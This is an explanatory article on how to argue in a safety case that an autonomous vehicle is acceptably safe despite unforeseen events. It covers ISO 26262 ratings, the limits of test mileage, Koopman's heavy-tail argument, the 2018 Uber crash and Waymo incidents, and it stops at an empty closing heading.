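# Arguing that an autonomous vehicle is safe despite surprising events it was not designed to handle

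## Safety cases, automotive safety goals and surprising events

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For an autonomous vehicle, meaning one that drives with no human at the wheel, the argument has to cover broken parts, sensors that miss things, deliberate attacks and events that the design team did not anticipate. Engineers can test a car against a fault they know about, but it is much less clear how to produce evidence about events they did not anticipate. One proposal is to give the risk from such events its own safety goal and limit, alongside the goals that car makers already set.

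An incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November 2026 illustrates the problem. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which patrol cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to give a crew time to clear debris or a crash ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). A driverless taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came up behind. Video described by the Associated Press in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) shows the car trying to get past the patrol cars. It headed for the fast lane and steered around an officer who swerved across, according to Barmann (2026) in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before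 police blocked it. Nobody was hurt. When Hogan, then new to California, first met a traffic break, he did not know what it was but slowed down and stayed behind.

How could a manufacturer show in advance, with evidence, that events like this one will be rare enough or harmless enough? Testing the vehicle in traffic breaks would answer this only for traffic breaks, and the next surprising event will probably be something else.

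### Hazard, risk and the shape of a safety case

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which deals with harm from malfunctioning electronics or software. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the standard's definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a frequent scratch and a very rare death can both matter. ISO 26262 counts only harm to people. UL 4600, a later standard written for autonomous vehicles, uses the broader term "loss event", which includes damage to property. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all planned safety measures are in place. It is never zero for a car on a public road, which is why the claim in a safety case is "acceptably safe" rather than "safe".

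A safety case usually has the shape of a tree. The main claim stands at the top, narrower claims support it, and evidence supports each of those. A much simplified one for a robotaxi might look like this:

```
CLAIM: The robotaxi is acceptably safe on the roads of city X
 |
 |-- Sub-claim: Broken parts and faulty software cause
 |   acceptably little harm
 |     Evidence: component failure rates; tests with
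 |               deliberately injected faults
 |
 |-- Sub-claim: A car with no faults copes with the traffic
 |   and weather of city X
 |     Evidence: simulation; track tests; supervised road tests
 |
 |-- Sub-claim: Attackers cannot gain dangerous control of the car
       Evidence: threat analysis; penetration tests
```

A critic can challenge such a tree in two ways. The evidence may be too weak to support the sub-claim above it, for example if all the road tests took place in dry weather. Or the top claim may be false even though every sub-claim is well supported, because the car can hurt people in a way that no branch covers. For example, a car that had never encountered a traffic break could pass every test under the middle branch if nobody had thought to include one in the tests.

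### How car makers set safety goals

Engineers usually work hazard by hazard. They list the ways a malfunction could hurt someone, combine each with the driving situations in which it might occur, and rate each combination on three scales.

| Factor | What the engineers estimate | Scale in ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly the event could injure people | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal) |
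| Exposure | How often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous | E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability) |
| Controllability | How well the driver, or others involved, could still avert the harm | C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) |

The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. The worst combination, S3 with E4 and C3, gives level D, which requires the most rigorous development and testing. Each step down on any one scale lowers the level by one. Below A, or where any rating is zero, the standard requires no ASIL and ordinary quality management is enough.

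Suppose power steering might fail on a fast road. The result could be fatal (S3), and cars spend a lot of time on fast roads (E4). If nearly every driver could still hold the lane by pulling harder on the wheel (C1), the hazard is rated level B. The engineers then write a safety goal, such as keeping the car steerable after any single fault in the steering system. They derive hardware and software requirements from that goal and collect evidence that the design meets them, to the standard required for level B. According to Koopman and Widen, the industry in practice treats the vehicle as safe once engineers have done this for every hazard on the list and no single hazard still presents an unreasonable risk.

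Two related standards lead to similar goals. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which means protection from harm caused by a system that works as built but whose specification or performance is inadequate. A triggering condition is the specific circumstance that turns this inadequacy into hazardous behaviour. A flooded road seems to have been one for Waymo. On faster roads, its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. Engineers list threats, rate how feasible each attack is and how much damage it could do, and set goals against the serious ones.

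### Surprises, edge cases, corner cases and bugs

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the word "surprise" its technical sense in *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020). He separates it from an ordinary software bug, where the developers knew what the system was supposed to do but built it wrongly. A surprise is a gap in the requirements, or something in the environment that the developers did not know was there. The term covers any event or condition missing from the vehicle's requirements, training or test plan. A team that checks its software against the specification has a fair chance of finding bugs, but it will miss a surprise because the specification omits it too.

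Two Waymo collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023 look like a surprise in this sense. A tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted where the pickup would go and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the prediction was wrong because the two vehicles persistently pointed in different directions. No one was injured, and the whole fleet had new software by 12 January 2024. Because cars with identical software share the same flaws, they can repeat a mistake that two unrelated human drivers would be unlikely to both make.

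NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on the December 2025 school-bus recall, describes Waymo cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with its red lights flashing and then moved off before the lights went out. The rule is in every driver's handbook and the cars were already responding to the bus, so the developers evidently knew what the system should do. By Koopman's 2020 test, this is closer to a bug. The November traffic break is harder to classify because the answer depends on what Waymo's requirements and training data contained, which is not clear from public accounts.

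The industry usually calls the source of a surprise an "edge case". Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, define it as a rare situation that needs specific design attention to make the response safe. "Rare" here means rare for one car but frequent enough to cause trouble across a fleet. Once engineers have found the situation and dealt with it, it is no longer an edge case. Some edge cases would seem strange to anyone, such as a unique road sign or an icy road in a tropical climate. Others would seem ordinary to a human driver, such as a light haze that causes the perception software to fail.

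A corner case is a combination of conditions that are each normal. Koopman, Kane and Black give the example of an iced-over road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A designer ought to expect each of these conditions, but the combination is unusual. A corner case is also an edge case only if the combination is rare and produces some new effect in the system's behaviour. If the car copes without special design work, it is not an edge case. Another of Waymo's recalls may be an example, since officers direct traffic and things block the view every day. As Claims Journal reported in *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly obstructed the officer, and a collision followed.

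In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman has since redefined an edge case as anything that the training data lacks or under-represents, however common it is on the road. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because the training data contained neither rain nor construction zones. He also says that any mistake by an autonomous vehicle, equipment defects aside, shows that it was under-trained on something. That would make the school-bus failures edge cases too. It also blurs the line between surprise and bug, since a learned system may fail because training did not produce the right behaviour, without any faulty line of code. The older distinction is still more useful for a safety case, because it separates what the developers could have checked before launch from what they had no reason to check.

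A surprise can end safely, as when Hogan encountered one on the freeway and slowed down. The danger comes from unhandled surprises, which are those that the vehicle and its support staff fail to respond to safely.

### Why surprises do not fit the usual method

The first difficulty is almost too simple to state: engineers cannot rate a hazard that nobody has listed. It has no severity, exposure or controllability, and so it gets no integrity level, no safety goal and no evidence. If one takes the simplest reading of risk, probability multiplied by severity, the residual risk per mile is

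R = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ) + U

Each p is the probability per mile that a listed hazard leads to harm, each s is the severity of that harm, and U is the risk from everything not on the list. The hazard-by-hazard method addresses the terms in the bracket, and a team could reduce them all to nearly zero and still know nothing about U.

U might be tiny, but that depends on how many unlisted situations there are, since situations that are negligible individually can add up. If a thousand kinds of event each cause one death per ten billion miles, together they cause one death per ten million miles. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require teams to add up the risks from unrelated hazards in this way, so even a team that had listed all thousand could find each one acceptable and miss the total.

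Removing the driver also removes a safeguard. In the steering example, the hazard was rated level B only because a human could keep the car in its lane. Without a driver, controllability becomes C3 and the same fault is rated level D, unless another system can take over. Engineers can respond to a known fault like this by adding a second steering motor. Losing the driver is a bigger problem for surprises, because the driver of a conventional car is a general-purpose defence against whatever the designers forgot. The safety argument for such a car relies on that defence without having to state it. An autonomous vehicle has only its own software and perhaps remote assistance from a person who advises it over a data link. Both help only if the vehicle detects in time that something is wrong.

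Human drivers also kept the car out of conditions it could not handle. An autonomous vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for. Safety standards traditionally limit the safety claim to a defined environment like this and rely on a human operator to stay within it. Koopman and Widen argue that without an operator, the vehicle must enforce the limits itself. It should refuse trips that would leave the domain, and it must respond acceptably safely when an unforeseen event suddenly forces it outside. Koopman's 2020 account also describes surprises in terms of the domain. Either the developers did not realise that something belonged in the domain's description, or they did not realise that it could push the vehicle outside the domain.

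Shrinking the operating domain is a quick remedy once a problem is known. According to Rivers, Waymo responded to the closed-lane incidents by temporarily keeping its cars off freeways altogether. This avoids both known and unknown surprises on freeways, but it also suspends freeway service. It does not address surprises on ordinary streets, such as the collision involving the obstructed officer, which happened at an intersection.

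### What counts as acceptable

The main automotive standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. In ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if people judge it "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", which leaves a lot open to interpretation. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), Koopman takes "absence of unreasonable risk" to mean, in practice, "not dangerous enough to be recalled". He compares it with calling food non-toxic, which is a lower standard than edible.

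The rival criterion is positive risk balance, which requires the automated vehicle to cause less harm than comparable human driving. Its appeal is that it is a single comparison, and Koopman and Widen identify it as the main criterion that Waymo and its then competitor Cruise promoted to the public. Koopman and Widen doubt that it is enough, because somebody has to decide which human drivers, on which roads, make a fair comparison. An overall improvement can also hide greater harm to some road users. In one of their hypothetical cases, total road deaths fall by half while pedestrian deaths double.

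The two criteria led to different conclusions in November 2026. Waymo said its cars had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a strongly positive balance if the comparison is fair. California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred them from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" because they kept driving into construction zones where people were working, and Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Both sides could be right about the facts, since the company was describing an average over many miles and the regulator was looking at a specific, recurring danger.

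Both criteria require an estimate of how often rare and unlisted events will cause harm. The obvious way to get one before launch is to drive the vehicle for a long time and count the events that do.

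## Why test driving cannot show that rare events are safe, 1993–2018

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before robotaxis. Regulators expect a critical system on an airliner to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that this requirement is reasonable, even though a billion hours is about 114,000 years. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

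The requirement formally excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini thought this exclusion was unreasonable and asked what evidence could show that a program met the same numerical requirement. They concluded that there was no adequate way to show this for complex software.

### The 1993 limits on testing

A mechanical engineer can test a beam at twice its working load and infer that it will hold at the normal load. Software has no such margin, because it fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of inputs, and testers usually have no single stress to increase. For example, a perception program that works in a rainstorm may still fail in a light haze.

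The remaining option is to run the program and watch. Suppose it runs for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer began with no opinion about its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini derived the chance that it will run for a further t hours without failing:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore justify only even odds that the next thousand will also be failure-free, and justifying the same odds for a billion hours takes a billion failure-free hours of testing. An observer may start with a favourable opinion of the program because of how the team designed it. But if they test for only 1,000 hours and want even odds of a million hours without failure, nearly all of their confidence must come from that initial opinion.

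Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testing one copy would take more than 1.1 million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure is far too little data for a good estimate.

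Fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini report that, in tests of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. Programmers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, which leaves the faults that rarely appear. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging record of one experimental program and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the airliner standard. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

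Another possible approach is to have two teams write the same program separately, so that one version may still work when the other fails. If the versions failed independently, the chance of both failing at once would be the product of their separate, small chances of failing. In experiments the gain was much smaller. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely than usual to make the other fail. Similarly, a car's two perception systems may both fail when it meets something strange.

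According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### The failure-free mileage formula

Road vehicles have an easier safety target than airliners. In 2013 about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 3.7 million hours, about 270 times the failure rate that aviation allows for a single critical system. Test miles can also be divided among a fleet of cars. It was therefore reasonable to ask whether test driving might be enough to show that cars are safe, even though test flying is not enough for aircraft.

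The calculation is short. Suppose a vehicle causes a death with probability r in each mile. Its chance of completing one mile without a death is 1 − r, and its chance of completing n miles is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very close to e^(−rn). A clean record is persuasive only if a car with an unacceptable death rate would have been unlikely to achieve it. For confidence C that the true rate is below r, the testers must drive so far that a car with rate r would have had at most a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

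e^(−rn) ≤ 1 − C, and therefore n ≥ −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. The testers have to drive three times the average distance between deaths without having one.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the policy research organisation RAND Corporation, put the human death rate into this formula in *Driving to Safety*. They used r = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, which gives 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had by then driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the same formula, that record shows with 95% confidence only that the fleet's death rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 200 times the human rate.

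*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a vehicle worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. It does not mean that the tested vehicle has a 95% probability of being safe. That probability also depends on what one believed before the test, which Bayesian methods can take into account.

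The 275 million miles is also a best case, because it assumes that no one dies during the test. By Kalra and Paddock's formula for tests that include deaths, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. They also calculated the distances needed to answer two more demanding questions. All the results below use 95% confidence, and the times are for the same 100 cars.

| Event (human rate per 100 million miles) | To show a rate no higher than the human one, given a clean record | To measure the rate to within 20% | To show a rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting this |
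|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries (77) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes (190) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

Crashes are common enough for a determined company to measure before launch, but deaths are not. The test distance needed also grows quickly as the car's performance gets closer to a human's. Showing a 5% improvement in the death rate, instead of 20%, would take 215 billion miles. A manufacturer that aims to be much safer than the average human driver would also have to drive farther without a death to show that it had met its target. Zhao and colleagues mention one death per ten billion miles as a likely kind of target, which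 would require about 30 billion miles without a death.

A larger fleet can cover the required miles sooner. Waymo's 4,488 cars of November 2026 would cover 275 million miles in a little over three months if each drove as much as a car in RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100. But a fleet of that size exists because the service has already launched. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told a congressional subcommittee that there was no proven, practical way to determine the safety of these vehicles before widespread use. She also said that they needed real-world driving to improve, and compared them with teenagers, who pose a risk to others while gaining the experience that makes them better drivers.

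### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation multiplied 1 − r by itself n times. Zhao and colleagues explain that this requires every mile to have the same probability of failure, and what happens in one mile not to affect any other. In practice, the software must be finished and the driving conditions must not change.

Developers change their software frequently. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, wrote that every update, perhaps every week, potentially invalidates the experience gathered before it. If a test team finds a dangerous fault, it has to fix it, but then the miles before the fix were driven by a slightly different car. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad fix can also introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. The only way they saw to regain confidence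 was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure from the fix.

Zhao and colleagues partly defend the assumption of a constant failure rate. A car may have a simple safety subsystem, separate from its machine-learned software, that can bring it to a safe stop. If that subsystem catches most dangerous mistakes, the overall failure rate might stay roughly steady while the learned software changes. Zhao and colleagues present this only as a first approximation, since an update can also change which mistakes the subsystem has to catch.

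The test roads also have to resemble the roads the vehicle will use later. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another, because nobody could measure how demanding an environment was. A company that drove 275 million miles on dry suburban streets would have evidence mainly about driving on such streets. Comparing that record with the figure of 1.09 would be wrong, because the figure covers every kind of road and includes motorcycles and heavy trucks. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to choose flattering comparisons, such as comparing results from easy driving conditions with an average that includes hard ones.

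Human supervision makes test miles harder to interpret. Before launch, a trained driver usually sits at the wheel and takes over when something seems about to go wrong, so a clean record may partly reflect good supervision. After a takeover, engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done alone, and the number of failures they count depends on how well they judge whether it would have crashed.

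### Koopman's two fleets

The mileage formula treats all fatal events as one total. When something goes wrong in testing, however, the development team fixes the cause and drives again. In 2018 Koopman argued that the benefit of this process depends heavily on how many different kinds of event make up the total.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two hypothetical fleets. Each is tested for a billion miles, which he put at about 25 round trips on every road in the world. The first fleet faces 100 kinds of unsafe surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Both fleets therefore begin testing with the same overall rate of one unsafe surprise per million miles.

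The effect of testing follows from the same exponential as before. If a kind of surprise has a rate of λ per mile, the chance that T miles of testing contain no example of it is e^(−λT). Assume that the engineers perfectly fix every kind they see at least once. Then only the unseen kinds still cause trouble, and the expected rate of surprises after testing is each kind's rate multiplied by its chance of being still unseen, added up over all the kinds:

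λ₁e^(−λ₁T) + λ₂e^(−λ₂T) + … + λₙe^(−λₙT)

| After a billion test miles | Fleet with 100 kinds | Fleet with 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each kind, λ | 10⁻⁸ per mile | 10⁻¹¹ per mile |
| Expected appearances of each kind, λT | 10 | 0.01 |
| Chance that a given kind is still unseen | e^(−10) ≈ 0.000045 | e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.99 |
| Kinds found and fixed | almost certainly all 100 | about 995 |
| Remaining rate of unsafe surprises | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per mile | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ per mile |
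| Average distance between unsafe surprises | about 22 billion miles | about 1.01 million miles |

The team with 100,000 kinds of problem to find makes almost ten times as many repairs, and its car ends up 1% better. The team fixed every problem it saw, but the next million miles will probably bring another that it has not seen.

Early in testing the two fleets look the same, because both have a surprise about every million miles. They differ in how often the surprises repeat. If the engineers logged a thousand surprises without fixing any, the fleet with 100 kinds would have met each kind about ten times, while the other would have met nearly a thousand kinds, with only about five repeats. The number of repeats is therefore evidence about how many kinds remain unseen, and later statistical work has used this.

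According to the formula, the team with 100,000 kinds of surprise would have to drive about 69 billion miles to halve its rate of surprises. No test fleet could drive that far, but people in the United States drive nearly three trillion miles a year and cover that distance in about eight days. A very large commercial fleet could therefore halve the rate in principle, but it would meet some 50,000 kinds of unsafe surprise for the first time on public roads.

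Koopman called the resulting limit a "heavy tail testing ceiling". A heavy tail is a distribution with so many kinds of rare event that together they carry substantial risk. In his 2026 essay on edge cases, he compares the problem to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets. The sample probably doesn't include the grand prize, which is the most important thing about the lottery.

Real traffic would presumably contain both common and rare kinds of surprise, and a mixture can be more misleading than either alone. Suppose that 50 of the more common kinds account for half of the initial rate of surprises, and 50,000 of the rarer kinds account for the other half. After 500 million miles, the distance between surprises has doubled from one million miles to two million. Another 500 million miles would increase it by only about 1%, because the more common kinds have almost gone by then,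 but managers who saw the first doubling might expect a second. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern of diminishing returns in their command and control software.

### How strong is the heavy-tail argument?

Koopman invented the numbers for both fleets. The claim that real traffic has a tail this heavy was a hypothesis in 2018, and he presented it as one. His slide on the real world had a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". His June post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, says only that such a distribution "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety by a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. The two fleets show what would follow if the tail were heavy, but they are not evidence that it is.

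A long list of possible failures is not enough to make the case either. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on an online forum, describes a hypothetical self-driving car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new problem. That gives 100⁶, or a trillion, places where something could go wrong, and the post concludes that fixing problems one at a time would barely reduce the total. One commenter objected that this makes the possible failures numerous, not likely. The objection is right, since a trillion kinds of failure, each with a probability of 10⁻²² per mile, would together cause only one failure per ten billion miles. But safety depends on the sum of the failure rates, and in 2018 nobody outside the companies had the data to estimate it.

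Another weakness of the argument is its assumption that every kind of surprise needs its own repair. Engineers who find that their software misses people in yellow raincoats might add pictures of many kinds of bright clothing, and so fix situations that no test car has met. If each repair in the 100,000-kind fleet fixed a thousand related kinds, only 100 separate repairs would be needed, and the need for each would show up once per 100 million miles. That is mathematically the same as the 100-kind fleet, which testing nearly cures. The argument therefore depends on how well repairs generalise. Koopman accepted in the June post that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situation would help, though he thought vehicles would also need to detect when they were facing a surprise.

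Real repairs, however, are less reliable than the perfect ones in the example. In the 2026 essay, Koopman says that retraining a learned system on an edge case may not fix how the system handles that case. He suspects that end-to-end learning, in which one large model turns sensor data into driving decisions, makes bad behaviour harder to correct, but he calls this speculation.

Simulation and closed test tracks do not solve this problem because, as Koopman notes in his slides, both test only the things someone has thought of. Simulation can cover far more miles than road testing. By 2020 Waymo had run more than ten billion simulated miles, compared with about 20 million on public roads. A simulator can also present a rare event thousands of times. Both methods are good for checking the response to a known kind of surprise, and they can turn up unexpected combinations of known elements. But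 they do not directly measure how often the real world will produce something that nobody put into the simulator.

### Surprises that arrive together

The calculations so far have assumed that surprises occur independently. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* lists reasons why they often would not. A flood or blizzard affects every vehicle in the area. On Halloween, pedestrians across a whole country wear clothes that may look unlike anything in the training data. A change to or from daylight saving time can expose the same timekeeping fault throughout a fleet, and an attacker can exploit one security flaw in many cars at once. The cars may then all fail in the same way, as the two Waymo cars did in Phoenix.

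This matters to a company that plans to fix problems as they appear. If 1,000 cars each drive 200 miles a day, a defect that causes a crash on average once per 100 million miles will cause one about every 500 days. If the crashes are independent, engineers who need two weeks to issue a fix face less than a 3% chance of a second crash while they work. But if the defect shows itself only in a type of storm that reaches the city once in ten years, the same long-run average means about seven cars crash in one night, leaving no time to issue a fix after the first crash.

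Koopman, Kane and Black compare this to what security engineers call a zero-day attack, in which an attacker uses a flaw before the manufacturer has a remedy. They point out that if a safety case argues that the company will notice each problem early and repair it before it does much harm, it has to address the possibility that many vehicles will encounter the problem at the same time.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from large mileages. For events tied to the calendar or the weather, the number of separate occasions matters more than the number of miles. In three months 5,000 cars can drive as far as 100 cars in 12.5 years, and the two distances count equally in the mileage formula. But the small fleet goes through at least twelve winters and twelve Halloweens, while the large one goes through at most one clock change and may miss winter entirely.

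Power failures can also overload remote assistance staff. In the 2026 essay, Koopman urges companies to plan for many robotaxis meeting edge cases at once, for example when part of a city loses power. A remote assistance centre with enough staff for an average hour may have far too few during such an event. A safety case that relies on remote staff to handle surprises needs evidence about the worst hour as well as the average.

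### The Uber crash in Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was 49 and was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat, but the automated system was driving.

The *Vehicle Automation Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructs what the software did. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. The software then classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. It therefore treated her as stationary, or as something travelling along the next lane, and did not predict that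 she would cross in front of the car.

Uber's software predicted the paths of most road users by giving each a likely goal, such as continuing along a lane, but it gave no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have projected the woman's path from her speed if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian, but it never did. Uber had also designed the software to hold back braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because it was worried that the car would react violently to false alarms. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

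This was a surprise in Koopman's sense because a requirement was missing, but the event was not rare. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and Koopman's slides from that October describe a pedestrian in the road as something to expect. The crash is therefore poor evidence for a heavy tail. It shows that a team can miss ordinary situations as well as unusual ones, and that a review of the requirements might have found the gap without any test driving.

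The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing causes. Koopman similarly concluded that, because failures are normal in immature technology, the safety argument for a test programme has to show that the human supervisor is alert and has time to respond.

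Uber changed its software after the crash. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

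## Unhandled surprises as a separate branch of the safety case, 2019–2020

Uber's new software closed one gap in the requirements, but only after a death had revealed it, and nobody knew how many other gaps remained. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) collected lessons from good and bad autonomous vehicle safety arguments they had seen. One of their suggestions was to admit in the safety case that some edge cases will remain at launch, and to argue about how much harm those will do. Excerpts from the paper went online the next month, including *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, which contains this suggestion. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019) deals with a related problem in testing.

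Koopman, Kane and Black doubted that a team could ever show it had found every edge case and designed a response to each. Formal proof might help, but every proof rests on assumptions that an edge case can violate. For immature systems, they therefore proposed the weaker claim that the vehicle will deal safely with the inevitable edge cases often enough to be acceptably safe. To support this claim, the company would watch aggressively for unusual situations and act on near misses and incidents before a similar situation causes a loss event. It would then argue that the probability of a loss event from the unhandled edge cases is low enough.

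The 2019 proposal requires that the remaining problems seldom hurt anyone while the team is still finding them. It superficially resembles a practice criticised in the same paper, which aerospace engineers call "fly-fix-fly", in which a team operates a system, fixes whatever goes wrong and carries on until the failures seem to have stopped. An argument based on that practice works only if the team has found nearly all the problems. It also lets the team explain away any number of failures, because a failure no longer counts once somebody claims that a patch fixed it.

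In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) examined the decision to launch. They imagined a company that simulates ten billion miles of driving, feeds the simulator with 100 million miles of recorded road data and checks the results with 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. If there are many different events this rare, the fleet will meet one of them far more often than once per 100 million miles. The company can therefore expect its car to be safe but remain very uncertain that it is.

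Koopman and Wagner would let such a company launch if it has done all the validation it practicably can, engineered the car rigorously, built a strong safety culture and committed to learning from every incident in service. They would not let it launch a low-quality car on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs, or release a car it suspects is unsafe and wait for several fatal crashes before acting. The public still bears the risk while the company resolves its uncertainty, so the potential size of that risk matters.

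### The argument as a tree

The excerpt on edge cases describes the proposal in a few sentences, without a diagram or formula. The tree below is a reconstruction that puts the proposal beside the goals car makers already set under the three ISO standards.

```
CLAIM: The total risk from the vehicle is acceptable
 |
 |-- Malfunctions cause acceptably little harm (ISO 26262)
 |
 |-- Known shortcomings of the intended function cause
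 |   acceptably little harm (ISO 21448)
 |
 |-- Attacks cause acceptably little harm (ISO/SAE 21434)
 |
 |-- Unhandled surprises cause acceptably little harm
       |-- Surprises are infrequent
       |-- The vehicle recognises them
       |-- Its response is safe
       |-- Engineers fix each kind before it recurs with harm
```

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns malfunctions and the intended function to the same two standards and the overall safety case to UL 4600. The branch for surprises is the addition, and only part of its content comes directly from the 2019 proposal.

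| Sub-claim | Evidence that could support it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises are infrequent | A count of surprises per mile on the intended roads | Reconstruction |
| The vehicle recognises them | The share of surprises, including those found later in recordings, that the vehicle flagged at the time | Reconstruction |
| Its response is safe | The share of surprises that ended in a safe manoeuvre or a safe stop | Koopman, Kane and Black |
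| Engineers fix each kind before it recurs with harm | Near-miss reports, repair times and checks that each repair worked | Koopman, Kane and Black |

Strength in one sub-claim can sometimes compensate for weakness in another. A car that meets surprises often may still be safe if it handles nearly all of them. The car also does not always need to recognize a surprise. If it is already passing a crowd at walking pace, it may do no harm even if it fails to notice that something is odd. At freeway speed, the same failure is much more likely to cause harm.

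The branch also addresses an objection that a reviewer could make to any safety case, that it is incomplete because it leaves out certain hazards. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for Britain's defence laboratory, give this as an example of a "defeater", meaning a reason to doubt a claim, and recommend writing defeaters into the case. They say that engineers will often deal with a defeater by judgement, working on it until it no longer seems significant. The safety case for a car on public roads always remains incomplete, and the surprise branch is an attempt to quantify the resulting risk.

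### The formula and a worked budget

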